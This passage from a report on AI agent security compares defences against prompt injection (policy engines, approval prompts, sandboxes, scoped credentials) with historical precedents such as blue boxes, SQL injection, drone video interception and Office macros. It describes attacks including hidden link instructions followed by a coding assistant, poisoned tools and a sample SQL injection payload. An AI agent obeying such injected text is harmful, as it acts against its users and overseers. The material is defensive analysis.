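Most of these designs shift the difficulty from securing the model to writing the policy. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and still finds cloud permission settings confusing, so he is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to write such rules. Having a model write them saves effort but makes security depend again on a component that can make mistakes. On a second test, called ASB, Progent's remaining failures mostly involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

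When a policy does not settle a case, the system usually asks the user. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired reviewers will approve unsafe actions. Even experts can make such mistakes. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

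An attacker can also exploit the approval process. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, describe an attacker who creates many plausible requests to wear the reviewer down. Warnings can also mislead reviewers. Choi and colleagues tested a tool that checks an agent's behaviour and refers suspicious cases to a person. It flagged 14 of 108 false-data attacks and allowed the rest. Of those 14, it gave the right reason for only one. A reviewer who checked the stated reason in the other 13 would have found no problem there and might have approved the action.

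Progent's 6% therefore matters, because people are more likely to read a prompt they rarely see. The prompt's content matters too. The user has a chance to notice the forged address if the prompt shows it and identifies a shared file as its source, but not if the prompt only asks whether to send an email to Bob.

### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

Other protections limit the damage after an attack succeeds. A sandbox confines a program to certain files, network addresses and system functions, so if hostile text makes an agent run a destructive command, the damage stays inside the sandbox. But a sandbox would not protect Bob's document, because the assistant needs both the document and the email tool to do its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider sandboxes and confirmation of sensitive actions good practice for every agent, in addition to the six patterns.

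Narrow credentials apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. OAuth scopes do this imperfectly, because they cover everything an agent might ever do for the user. An agent with permission to read and export a company's records keeps both permissions even when the user only wants a summary.

Zhu and Wang propose issuing a short-lived certificate for each request, which can reduce the agent's standing permissions but never add to them. If the user asks for a summary, the certificate would hide the export tool and block any attempt to call it. If the user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete one, the first certificate allows only searching. After the user chooses a record, the system issues a second certificate that covers only that record.

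In 306 trials with real models, the system allowed no unsafe actions. It accepted some unsafe requests as drafts for a person to review, at rates of 9% to 27% across the runs. Zhu and Wang could eliminate these drafts, but only by blocking much more legitimate work. The tasks were artificial, and the system's main weakness was turning a user's words into a precise certificate.

### What products use

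Many products, including coding agents such as Claude Code and assistants such as OpenClaw, already use approval prompts or sandboxes. Pirch and colleagues describe a group of products that run an existing agent inside a restricted environment, because adding security to the agent itself is difficult. Docker Sandbox can run many agents, while Nvidia's NemoClaw is made for OpenClaw.

Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, including NemoClaw and the security-focused IronClaw, and found that none kept trusted and untrusted text apart as the two-model pattern requires. All four also ran their file access checks with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code may be able to get around the checks. Some of the agents' security rules were only written instructions that later text can override.

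Shi and colleagues added Progent to existing products, including agents built with LangChain and OpenAI's software kit and the coding agent OpenHands, and attack success fell to about 1% in each case. These were experiments on AgentDojo's short tasks, not deployments. Companies are already using agents that fail the Rule of Two. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says that agents in businesses often have access to private data, read untrusted content and can communicate externally.

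## Have earlier technologies gone through the same course?

Several earlier technologies came into wide use with a channel open to outsiders, and protection followed years or decades later. Well-documented examples are the telephone network, the Predator drone, websites built on databases, and Microsoft Office. They needed different repairs, and only some of those repairs can work for AI agents.

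### The telephone network

From the 1940s, AT&T automated long-distance calls in the United States by using audible tones to signal between exchanges. A tone of 2,600 hertz marked a trunk (a line between exchanges) as idle, and pairs of other tones stood for the digits of a phone number. The same trunk carried both the tones and the conversation. This is in-band control, in which commands travel over the same path as ordinary data. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Ritchie and Menard, 1978), by two engineers at AT&T's Bell Labs, describes it as the most practical and economical method until the 1970s.

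The network was safe as long as callers didn't make the tones themselves. Someone who did could get a free call like this:

1. The caller dials a free long-distance number. The local exchange records a free call and connects a trunk.
2. The caller plays 2,600 hertz into the phone. The distant exchange responds as if the caller had hung up, but the local exchange ignores the tone and keeps the line open.
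3. The caller stops the tone, and the distant exchange waits for a new number.
4. The caller plays the tone pairs for any number, and the distant exchange connects the call. The local exchange still has it down as free.

The first known caller to exploit the network did so in the mid-1950s, according to Washington State Magazine. Bell then made the method much easier to learn by describing the network's signalling in its technical journal in November 1960. Ralph Barclay, an 18-year-old engineering student, read the article in his university library and built a device to make the tones. He put a later version in a blue metal box, and "blue box" became the name for all such devices. Police arrested him the following summer, and he received a suspended sentence.

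AT&T responded with surveillance and prosecutions. It installed automatic equipment to detect fraudulent calls, and one monitoring project, Greenstar, tapped about 33 million calls, according to *News, Updates, and Events* on the website for the book *Exploding the Phone*. *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article by Gum and Oxford in AT&T's own magazine, reports 160 arrests and 144 convictions in 1976.

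The known losses were small for a company of AT&T's size. Gum and Oxford put all long-distance fraud in 1977 at $27 million, mostly from methods such as false credit card numbers. That was 0.15% of the year's long-distance revenue, which was $18 billion according to the 1978 newspaper article *Captain Crunch’s secrets, or beating the phone system*. AT&T could prove only about $1 million a year in losses from electronic devices, though the true amount may have been many times higher.

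Engineers knew how to separate signals from voices long before anyone built a blue box. Dahlbom and Ryan, writing in the same journal issue as Ritchie and Menard, describe a 1922 trial in which a telegraph circuit carried the signals for 30 telephone trunks. The system ran between New York and Philadelphia into the 1940s. It spread to few other cities because its mechanical parts cost a lot to maintain and few routes had enough trunks to justify it.

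Fraud was also a minor reason for returning to the idea. Ritchie and Menard list four faults of the tones: they were slow, could convey few kinds of signal, were open to interference, and needed expensive equipment at both ends of every trunk. Their discussion of interference includes only half a sentence on fraud. Bell's engineers had known about these faults for years but had found no good alternative for their electromechanical exchanges, in which AT&T had invested heavily. In the early 1960s it became clear that electronic exchanges would replace the electromechanical ones and would need a faster way to communicate.

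The result was Common Channel Interoffice Signaling, which sent the control signals over separate data links between exchanges. AT&T opened the first link in May 1976, between Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago, about 15 years after Barclay's first box. The system was nearly identical to Signalling System No. 6, a standard that an international committee had first approved in 1968. The committee defined the successor to No. 6, Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), in 1980, and telephone companies adopted it over the following decade.

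A blue box had no effect on a trunk with separate signalling, because the exchanges no longer accepted control signals from the voice path, but it still worked on older trunks. AT&T expected to convert about 80% of its long-distance trunks by 1985, and some tone signalling survived in the United States and Canada until the early 2000s, according to the enthusiast site Telephone World.

### What separate signalling left open

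SS7 stopped callers from sending commands to the network, but it trusts the telephone companies connected to it. It doesn't robustly check where messages come from, and it doesn't encrypt them. Its designers could accept this because the few connected operators trusted each other. More than 1,000 operators are now connected, and some rent out access, according to IlSoftware.it's *Reti mobili sotto attacco*, which reports on research by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto.

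An attacker with access to the signalling network can send the same requests that operators use to handle roaming. In November 2024, someone used such requests to try to locate a prominent customer of a Middle Eastern operator. The requests carried network addresses linked to Cambodia, Mozambique, Sweden, Italy, Liechtenstein and Uganda. The attacker did not have to install anything on the customer's phone. Diameter, the protocol that 4G networks use for the same purpose, has better protections, but operators often leave some of these out or keep supporting the older system.

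Attackers can also break into an operator and send messages from there. In November 2026, the telecoms security company Enea described a group it calls SilentAir, which had taken over equipment at operators in at least six Asian countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hacked Asian Telcos Used to Intercept Taiwanese Calls and Texts* reports that the group intercepted calls and messages, mainly those of people in Taiwan. Some received login codes by text moments after the interception began, which suggests the group was trying to get into their other accounts. 404 Media's *Cyber Official Speaks Out, Reveals Mobile Network Attacks in U.S.* reports that an official at the US government's cybersecurity agency told the telecoms regulator that attackers had repeatedly tracked people inside the country through SS7 and similar systems.

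Blue boxes resemble takeover by content because the caller used them to send orders through a channel meant for speech. SilentAir's attacks are takeovers by connection. Moving the orders to a separate channel solved the first problem but not the second, which requires checking who is sending them.

### Predator drones

The Predator, a US surveillance drone that later carried missiles, had a command link for its pilot's orders and a video link that sent troops the view from its camera. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Intercepting Predator Video* (Schneier on Security, December 2009) that the military had always encrypted the command link but broadcast the video unencrypted. Anyone who could receive the video signal could watch it, but this gave them no control over the aircraft.

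The Air Force knew by October 1999 that the Predator drone was designed for unencrypted data links, according to CBS News' *U.S. was Warned of Predator Drone Hacking*, which cites an Air Force presentation from that month. In 2002, CBS reported that a British engineer who scanned satellite signals as a hobby had come across NATO video from the Balkans. A 2005 report for the head of the CIA concluded that a relative of Saddam Hussein had probably picked up drone video before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

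Members of the Joint Staff, who advise the country's most senior officers, discussed the problem in 2004 and 2005. They considered insurgents too unsophisticated to exploit it, but some feared that Russia or China would alter the video so that a commander saw an empty landscape while enemy tanks approached. Their superiors largely dismissed this concern because roadside bombs and other immediate dangers seemed more important, according to Fox News' *Officers Warned of Flaw in U.S. Drones in 2004*.

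The assumption about insurgents turned out to be wrong. In December 2008, US forces captured a militant in Iraq whose laptop held recorded drone video, and they found more on other laptops in July 2009. The militants had used SkyGrabber, a $25.95 program that captures files other people download by satellite, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. De Luce (2009), in *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones*, reports no evidence that militants could control the drones or interfere with their flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Long-time Coming* reports that the top US military officer also said he knew of no operational damage.

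It isn't entirely clear which signal the militants received. CBS blamed a satellite link, while Wired described a direct radio broadcast from the aircraft. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin noted the disagreement in *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009) and pointed out that a direct broadcast would be little safer than a satellite link. From a drone at 1,500 metres, a signal over flat ground can reach receivers almost 140 kilometres away. According to Jonjic-Beitter's *Mehrheit der US-Drohnen sendet unverschlüsselte Videosignale*, by 2012 the satellite link was encrypted but the broadcast to troops was not.

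Schneier thought that leaving the video unencrypted was "almost certainly the right decision". He argued that encryption is easy but that every viewer then needs a key. Pilots at desks on American bases could manage that, but the video went to soldiers of several nationalities with different security clearances, often in the field. A missing key could leave them without video when they needed it. He also argued that an insurgent who saw a few minutes of video without context would learn little.

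There are two good objections to this. First, a target who recognised his own house would know to leave, and commanders often kept a drone over one place for days to learn people's habits. Second, satellite television companies had found a way to manage keys for a broadcast. One commenter on Schneier's essay pointed out that each receiver can have its own key, which the broadcaster cancels if the receiver goes missing. Another replied that this only works if the broadcaster knows all the receivers, and that the military often didn't, because its allies changed and some ground stations couldn't transmit.

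Bellovin was more concerned with how the original decision not to encrypt the video had held up over time than with whether it was right. In 1995, equipment to encrypt video was uncommon and would have added cost and weight, and the United States saw no major enemy. The military then built many ground stations to receive the unencrypted signal, so it could no longer upgrade quickly by the time interception was cheap.

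After the story became public in December 2009, an unnamed defence official told reporters that the problem had been "taken care of", according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). Other officials gave 2014 as the target for encrypting all the video. *UAV video remains free to download* (2012) reports that the work was only 30% to 50% complete in October 2012, partly because the encryption boxes were heavy and crews often had to remove other equipment to fit them.

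The Predator is a good precedent for an MCP server without a login, because the protection already existed and the military had to fit it to equipment already in use. It is a poor precedent for prompt injection, because an agent's model can treat incoming data as orders and the Predator's controls could not. The closest parallel to prompt injection is the altered video that officers feared in 2004. Like the false data Choi and colleagues planted, it would have led someone with legitimate control to make a bad decision, however well the command link was protected.

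### SQL injection

Many websites keep their data in a database and query it in SQL, a language for database commands. Suppose a program looks up a customer by inserting whatever the user types into a command:

```
"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + input + "'"
```

This works if the user types a name. If the user types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the database receives a different command:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
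```

The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. The added condition is always true, so the database returns every customer. Depending on the database and its permissions, an attacker may also be able to change or delete records. The programmer assumed that users would type only values.

The security researcher Jeff Forristal published the first well-known description of this attack in the hacker magazine Phrack in December 1998. Programmers already had the remedy, called a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder, such as `WHERE name = ?`, and supplies the user's input separately. The database works out the command's structure without the input, so nothing the user types can change that structure. In the example, the database would look for a customer named `x' OR 'a'='a`.

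This repair is about as complete as a security repair can be, but the flaw persists because every programmer has to apply the repair to every query. In a theft that came to light in 2009, attackers used SQL injection to take about 130 million card numbers from the payment company Heartland and several retailers. In 2023, a criminal group used the same kind of flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

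Some developers of MCP servers are repeating the mistake. In research presented in 2026, the internet services and security company Akamai used an automated, AI-supported tool to review how about 300 official MCP servers communicated with the databases or services behind them. Akamai reported flaws in three of the servers.

The server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data, had the clearest case of SQL injection. It verified each user's token, gave the user a clearance level and checked queries before running them. But it put one parameter, the database name, at the front of the command without checking it. An attacker could therefore supply a complete SQL command as the database name. The server's checker examined only the first part of the combined text, so it could miss the rest.

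A placeholder probably would not have prevented this attack, because databases generally accept placeholders only for values, not for the names of databases or tables. The usual defense is to check names against a list of permitted ones. The attacker needed access to a client connected to the server, but an agent is such a client, so an injected instruction could in principle make it supply the malicious name.

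The other two servers had no login. One, for the Apache Pinot database, accepted connections from any network that could reach it and ran any query that began with SELECT, the SQL word for reading data. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Parameterised queries don't protect a server like this, because its purpose is to run whole commands that an agent writes. Its safety depends on who may connect and what the server's own database account may do. The third server, for Alibaba's database service, let anyone search descriptions of a customer's database tables, which can reveal what the customer stores.

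The vendors' responses also varied. Akamai contacted StarTree, the company behind the Pinot server, on 30 September 2025. StarTree added an OAuth login two weeks later, but it is optional, and the weak query check is still in the code. Apache learned of the Doris flaw on 27 November and issued a patch on 30 December. Alibaba decided after eight days not to fix its server.

Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem. Three out of about 300 is only 1%, which is weak support for that claim, although an automated review may have missed flaws. The findings show that new software connecting agents to databases can still lack a fix that predates most current programmers' careers.

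### Office macros

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. Microsoft added a powerful macro language to Word and Excel in the 1990s so companies could automate routine work, such as filling in invoices. This turned the document into a command channel, because opening it could run the author's program with the reader's access. This was safe only if readers could trust the author of every document they opened.

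In 1995, the Concept virus showed that a macro could copy itself from one Word document to another. Microsoft responded by adding a warning to Word 97 that let users choose whether to enable a document's macros.

The Melissa virus spread by email on 26 March 1999. It arrived as a Word document from someone the recipient knew, with a message saying it was the document they had asked for. If the recipient opened it and allowed its macro to run, the macro sent the document to the first 50 entries in their Outlook address book. It also lowered Word's macro protection and infected other documents. Melissa wasn't written to destroy files, but it generated so much email that some companies, including Microsoft, had to shut down their mail systems.

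Microsoft added more restrictions over the next two decades. From 2007, Office kept macros off until the user clicked a button, and ordinary documents used a file format that could not contain macros. The button still relied on the user's judgement, which Melissa had also exploited. Criminals sent documents that told users to click the button, for instance to reveal supposedly protected text.

In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros by default in files from the internet and would no longer offer the one-click button for enabling them. It began the change that spring, withdrew it in July after users complained, and restored it later that month, 23 years after the Melissa virus. Users can still unblock a file through its settings, and criminals have turned to other file types, such as shortcuts and disk images.

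Microsoft could have blocked macros in files from the internet much earlier, but that would have disrupted companies that relied on them. Office can distinguish a macro from a document's text, so it can disable the macro and still display the document. When a model reads a hostile email, the malicious instructions are part of the text, so there is no separate component to disable. Microsoft also relied for years on users to decide whether to click a button that enabled macros. This is a closer precedent for agents, since many of them also leave the final decision to a user who wants to get on with the task.

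### Three kinds of repair

| Channel | Assumption | Weakness known | Exploited | Main repair | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone trunks | Callers won't imitate the tones | By 1961 | From the mid-1950s | Separate signalling, from 1976 | Tones on older trunks; SS7's trust in operators |
| Predator video | Local enemies can't receive it | 1990s | By 2008, probably by 2003 | Encryption, due by 2014 | At least half the work, as of October 2012 |
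| SQL commands | Users type only values | 1998 | By the early 2000s | Parameterised queries, available from the start | Programs that don't use them |
| Office documents | Readers know whom to trust | 1995 | 1995; Melissa in 1999 | Blocking by default, 2022 | Manual unblocking; other file types |

The Predator drone's video was unencrypted. Encrypting it didn't change what the video was for, and most of the delay came from weight, key management and the number of machines already in service. MCP servers without authentication also lack a protection that can be added without changing their purpose. The MCP standard gained an authorization scheme within five months of its release, much faster than the Predator gained encryption, but many live servers still don't require authentication.

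The telephone network needed a new design because AT&T could not restrict access to the control tones. Callers were entitled to use the voice path, and the exchanges acted on any control tones that arrived on it. The fix had to wait for a new generation of exchanges.

SQL injection persists even though programmers have had a good fix all along. Microsoft, too, could have turned off macros by default long before it did. But Microsoft could change that default for all its users at once, whereas nobody can fix every program that builds an SQL command at once. OAuth flaws on MCP servers are more like SQL injection, because the rules exist but thousands of separate developers have to follow them.

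### Can language models copy the telephone's repair?

In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, May 2024), Bruce Schneier argues that prompt injection repeats a security problem of the telephone network, which carried voices and commands on the same channel. AT&T could change its tones, make them more complicated or try to keep them secret, but none of this could stop attacks on the network in general while the channel was shared. He puts SQL injection in the same category. Language models also mix commands with data, so developers can block each attack they learn of, but attackers can always write another.

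He argues that language models cannot adopt the telephone's solution, because their usefulness depends on letting data affect what they do. Defences would therefore be piecemeal, such as training, filters and limits on access. He advises engineers to consider a narrower system when it is enough for the task. For example, a camera that only reads number plates is harder to mislead than a general model that can understand a sign with instructions to ignore a car.

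The history of telephone signalling supports the main point. Schneier credits SS7 with separating commands from voices, but AT&T had begun doing this in 1976 with an earlier system. Callers lost nothing from the separation, because nobody needed to operate a trunk by speaking into it. Connecting a long-distance call could take 10 to 20 seconds, and Ritchie and Menard expected the separation to cut that to about two.

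Fully separating commands from data would make agents less useful in some ways, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads. But designs such as CaMeL partly separate the two, so Schneier's claim that this can't be done is too strong for tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

Schneier expects researchers to find a way someday to separate the command and data paths inside a model. Developers would still have to control who can send on the command path. Telephone companies separated their paths in the 1970s and 1980s, and attackers still get into the command path through operators that the network trusts.

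## Why are channels left open at first, and must they be?

Channels tend to start open because the people who could secure them gain more by releasing early and lose little when an attack succeeds. But some systems had strong protection from their first release, usually because it worked without other people having to change their software first.

### Four explanations

The best known explanation is economic. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) notes that many products become more valuable as more people use them, so an early lead can turn into lasting dominance, especially if customers find it expensive to switch. A company building such a platform also needs other developers to write software for it, and compulsory security makes their work harder. It can therefore be rational to ship early and get the product right by version three. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics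 of Information Security* (2006) adds that once a platform has won its market, its owner may try to lock users in by installing more security than they need.

Security also suffers when the party that could prevent an attack doesn't bear the loss from it. Anderson and Moore compare American and British banks. When a customer disputed a card transaction, an American bank had to refund the money unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could generally insist that their cash machines were secure and the customer was mistaken. British banks spent more on security than American banks but still suffered more fraud, because their staff knew that complaints wouldn't be taken seriously and became careless.

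Software companies have little reason to provide security, because buyers can't see how secure a product is and so won't pay extra for it. Anderson and Moore illustrate this with an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer choosing at random would offer about $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls towards $1,000.

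If channels are left open mainly for economic reasons, companies will leave out protections they already know about. They will improve security fastest where they bear the losses or where buyers can compare products.

A channel may also be left open because it was safe where it was first used. The telephone companies that first used SS7 could trust each other, and the danger came when many more operators joined. In such cases the design fails only after people move it to a new setting.

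Compatibility explains why a channel stays open better than why it starts open. Once others have built on an open channel, closing it breaks their work, so protections arrive late and remain optional. Some protections are also of little use until many others adopt them. Anderson and Moore give the example of DNSSEC, a slowly spreading protection for the system that turns domain names into internet addresses. SSH, a program for encrypted remote login, spread more easily because a single company could benefit from using it on its own.

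Designers may also fail to foresee an attack on something nobody yet has a reason to attack. If so, the weakness should surprise them.

### MCP's move from local to remote servers

Local MCP servers have no login because they run in a trusted setting, where a password would add little. That reason doesn't apply to the HTTP transport in the first specification, which allowed connections over the open network but had no standard way to log in.

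Individual developers can do the same without noticing. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, gives the example of a server that reports the weather at a location. A developer might deploy it without restrictions, and someone might later adapt it to handle data about the people or equipment there.

Eykholt and colleagues found similar mistakes in the two proprietary agent systems they tested in 2025. One team ran its coding assistant on cloud infrastructure that had previously hosted ordinary applications. The monitoring there treated activity from internal services as trusted, so it raised no alarm when hostile text made the assistant run commands. The developers of the other system, a platform for designing custom agents, imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before using an agent for real work. However,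 customers could publish agents straight from the platform.

Lack of foresight is a poor explanation for why MCP's channels were left open at first. OAuth 2.0 had existed since 2012, researchers had described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and MCP's designers acknowledged in the first specification that the protocol could not enforce its own security principles. The NSA compares MCP with early web protocols because both left a great deal to developers, but MCP's designers, unlike the web's first designers, had a ready-made authorization standard to adopt.

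The economic explanation fits better. MCP becomes more useful as more tools support it, and its maintainers have tried to make tools easy to build and connect. Automatic client registration, for instance, spares users a manual step. Authorization is still optional, and the NSA concludes that MCP's spread "has outpaced the development of its security model". MCP shows no sign yet of the excessive security that Anderson and Moore expect from a dominant platform. It is an open standard, which makes it harder for one company to use the login rules to lock in customers.

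Attacks also mostly harm people who did not build the software. The frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested are downloaded more than 500 million times a month in total, yet all the organisations that received the study's reports declined responsibility for fixing poisoned tools.

The developers of the coding assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested took a similar position, saying that users who tagged an issue for the assistant were consenting "to any and all actions performed by the agent". The testers then hid instructions in a link with no visible text. A person reviewing the issue saw only a blank space, but the assistant read the instructions, so the user had approved something they could not see.

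Users can't easily judge the safety of add-ons either. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a study of 67,453 skills that developers submitted to OpenClaw's marketplace. Of the skills flagged by at least one of three scanners, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and 0.69% by all three. The scanners look for different things, so their results can differ without any being wrong, but a student or office worker has no way to decide which result to trust.

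Models' security is now easier to compare because outside groups publish how often prompt injection succeeds against each one. The best models have also become much more resistant to it, as the economic explanation predicts, though developers had other reasons to improve them.

Compatibility has mattered more since the release, because the maintainers have to keep old features working for a time. Logins on MCP servers will probably spread faster than the defence against mix-up attacks. An operator who adds a login keeps strangers out at once, while the mix-up defence needs changes to both the authorization server and the client.

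### Systems that started with protection

The telephone network, the Predator drone, SQL injection and Office macros are well-known examples because they went wrong, so they can't show how often new technologies start out insecure. There are also clear examples of technologies that started out secure.

SSH had encryption from the start. Tatu Ylönen wrote it in 1995 after an attacker collected passwords on his university's network. SSH replaced programs that sent passwords unencrypted, and people could use it on the networks and computers they already had.

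Google released its Chrome browser in 2008 with a sandbox around the part that interprets web pages, so a malicious page that exploited a flaw there couldn't freely read the user's files. Google could do this because existing websites worked in the sandbox without changes. But the first design did not fully isolate different sites' pages from each other, and Google did not make that isolation standard on desktop computers until 2018.

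When Apple opened its App Store in 2008, iPhones would run only apps that Apple had approved and signed, and the system confined each app to a sandbox. Apple controlled the hardware, the operating system and the only official store, and there were no existing third-party apps for the rules to break. It also took 30% of the price of each app, so it profited from controlling what people installed. But on the original iPhone, released a year earlier, the built-in programs ran with full administrative access, and researchers soon showed that a malicious web page could take over the phone.

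All three products were second attempts. They followed less secure products that had shown what attackers would do, so they don't prove that the first product of its kind can be secure. Agents are also partly a second attempt, because developers already knew how to build logins, sandboxes and signed software when they released the first agents. But they had much less experience with models that read hostile text.

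MCP's maintainers have less control than Apple, because the standard's purpose is to let any client connect to any server. A company that runs its own agent could restrict the agent to tools the company has checked. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers now offer directories of vetted tools but let users add others. This keeps the agent useful, but users who add their own tools lose the benefit of the vetting.

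These examples of success were chosen as selectively as the failures. A fair test would list many products at release, record what protection each had and follow them all for years. There is good evidence that products are commonly insecure at first where releasing quickly is an advantage, but without such a test there is no reliable estimate of how common this is.

### Does software become safer with age?

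Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) studied seven and a half years of records from OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. (Anderson and Moore's summary names FreeBSD, a related system.) Reports of flaws in the original, unchanged code became less frequent over time. The improvement was slow, since the original flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

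One unusually careful project can't settle the question. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that if a program has very many hidden flaws, removing one hardly affects an attacker's chance of finding another. A patch can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Ozment found that different people tend to discover the same flaws, which is a reason to fix them. Anderson and Moore also cite work by Ashish Arora and colleagues, who found that companies fixed flaws faster after public disclosure. Attacks increased, but the number of reported flaws fell over time.

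The OpenBSD result is about code that stayed the same, but agents change quickly. OpenClaw's developers, for example, weakened an existing protection just by adding new settings. Developers also replace models within months, and the replacement may be worse. Mistral's newer model was worse than its older one at resisting poisoned tools.

### When both sides use AI to find flaws

AI helps defenders find flaws, as AISLE showed with OpenClaw. Attackers can use the same methods, and a calculation in Anderson's 2001 paper helps show which side gains.

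Suppose a large program has 1,000,000 flaws, and finding any particular one takes 1,000,000,000 hours of testing on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one flaw. A defender who tests for 10,000,000 hours can expect to find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the defender has probably missed the one the attacker found. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which don't follow from his own assumptions.)

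Now suppose AI multiplies both sides' testing by k. The attacker finds about k flaws, and the chance that the defender has missed any given one is e^(−0.01k). The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is therefore about:

k × e^(−0.01k)

| Testing on both sides | Flaws the attacker finds | Share of all flaws the defender finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Anderson's example | 1 | 1% | 1 |
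| 10 times as much | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.05 |

Under these assumptions, AI makes the defender's position much worse at first and improves it only after the defender has found nearly every flaw. The real outcome could differ a lot, because some flaws are easier to find than others and new code adds new ones. The calculation also assumes that the defender fixes each flaw immediately and that every user installs the fix.

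It doesn't apply to prompt injection at all, because a model has no fixed list of flaws for a defender to work through.

Anderson suggests two ways to improve the defender's odds. A single change may remove a whole class of flaws, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection. Developers can also keep the security-critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly. Designs such as CaMeL and Progent take the second approach, using a fairly small program to control what the agent may do. Anderson doubted that such a small core would reach the market soon, because it would make application developers' work harder. Agents fail to complete some tasks under these designs, which is a similar drawback.

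### Publishing a fix and installing it

A user remains exposed to a known flaw for two periods:

time exposed = time until developers publish a fix + time until the user's copy has it

Developers of agent software can make the first period very short, as OpenClaw's did when they fixed ClawJacked within a day.

The second period depends mainly on who runs the software. When Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, customers had to do nothing. The owner of a self-hosted agent has to install the update, and many owners have little technical knowledge. SecurityScorecard's count of vulnerable OpenClaw installations suggests that many were running old versions. But the published counts don't follow the same installations over time, so they don't show how long owners took to update.

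Some copies will never get a fix. The NSA warns that many popular MCP servers, including ones that handle files, databases and web browsers, no longer have active maintainers. Organisations that use them have to replace them or repair the code themselves.

Automatic updates shorten the second period but create another channel for attackers, because a system that installs every new version immediately will also install a malicious one. In early 2026, someone stole the publishing credentials of a maintainer of Axios, a widely used software package, and released a malicious version. Zheng and colleagues report that the attack affected computers running OpenClaw.

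A new model can reach users of a hosted agent as quickly as any other update, but it only lowers the chance that a hostile instruction works. Users are still exposed after the update, whereas installing the fix for a flaw in ordinary code ends their exposure to that flaw.

### Secure defaults and official guidance

OpenClaw 2.0 blocks network installations without authentication by default, which should reduce exposure among new users. This change doesn't protect older installations whose owners never update, and no published count measures its effect separately.

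Eykholt and colleagues don't want developers or users to have to be security experts. They propose ready-made, hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple command. If secure software were also the easiest to build, competition for users would do less harm.

Government agencies have mostly offered advice. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, came out on 1 May. It advises organisations to:

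- use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and consider whether something simpler would do;
- never give an agent broad or unrestricted access;
- start with little access and autonomy, and add more only as the agent proves reliable;
- make agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain;
- have the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

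Under this approach, an agent would have to earn access, whereas agents now usually start with it and lose it after an attack. It would also rule out much of what people already do with agents, such as letting them manage a mailbox. The guidance is meant for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, but it is not binding.

The NSA's MCP guidance followed later in May. It recommends choosing servers that are still maintained, running tools in sandboxes, treating each tool's output as untrusted and searching one's own network for open MCP servers. It also recommends signing messages and giving them an expiry time, so that an attacker can't alter them or resend them later. The NSA wrote the guidance for US national security systems, the military and defence contractors, but it too is only advice.

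No published study measures the effect of either document. The closest evidence is Maloyan and Namiot's experiment with AttestMCP, but message authentication was only part of that system, and it can't stop a trusted server from passing on hostile text.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 represents the industry's view and imposes no duties. It treats security as a shared responsibility, in which model developers should train against prompt injection, the companies that deploy agents should restrict and monitor them, and users should be careful about the permissions they grant. The Forum also acknowledges that security measures can inconvenience users. For example, an agent that loses its permission right after each task is safer, but awkward to use for a daily job.

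Dividing the work this way makes sense because no single party controls every layer, but it doesn't settle who is liable when an attack succeeds. Anderson and Moore cite the legal principle that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. Without such a rule, each company can still say that another layer is responsible, as the framework developers did.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

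The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does create legal duties for companies that sell hardware or software in the EU that connects to a device or network, even if the companies are based elsewhere. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must make these products secure by design and by default. They must also assess the risks and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*.

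Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on sale. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. National authorities enforce the rules, as The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* reports.

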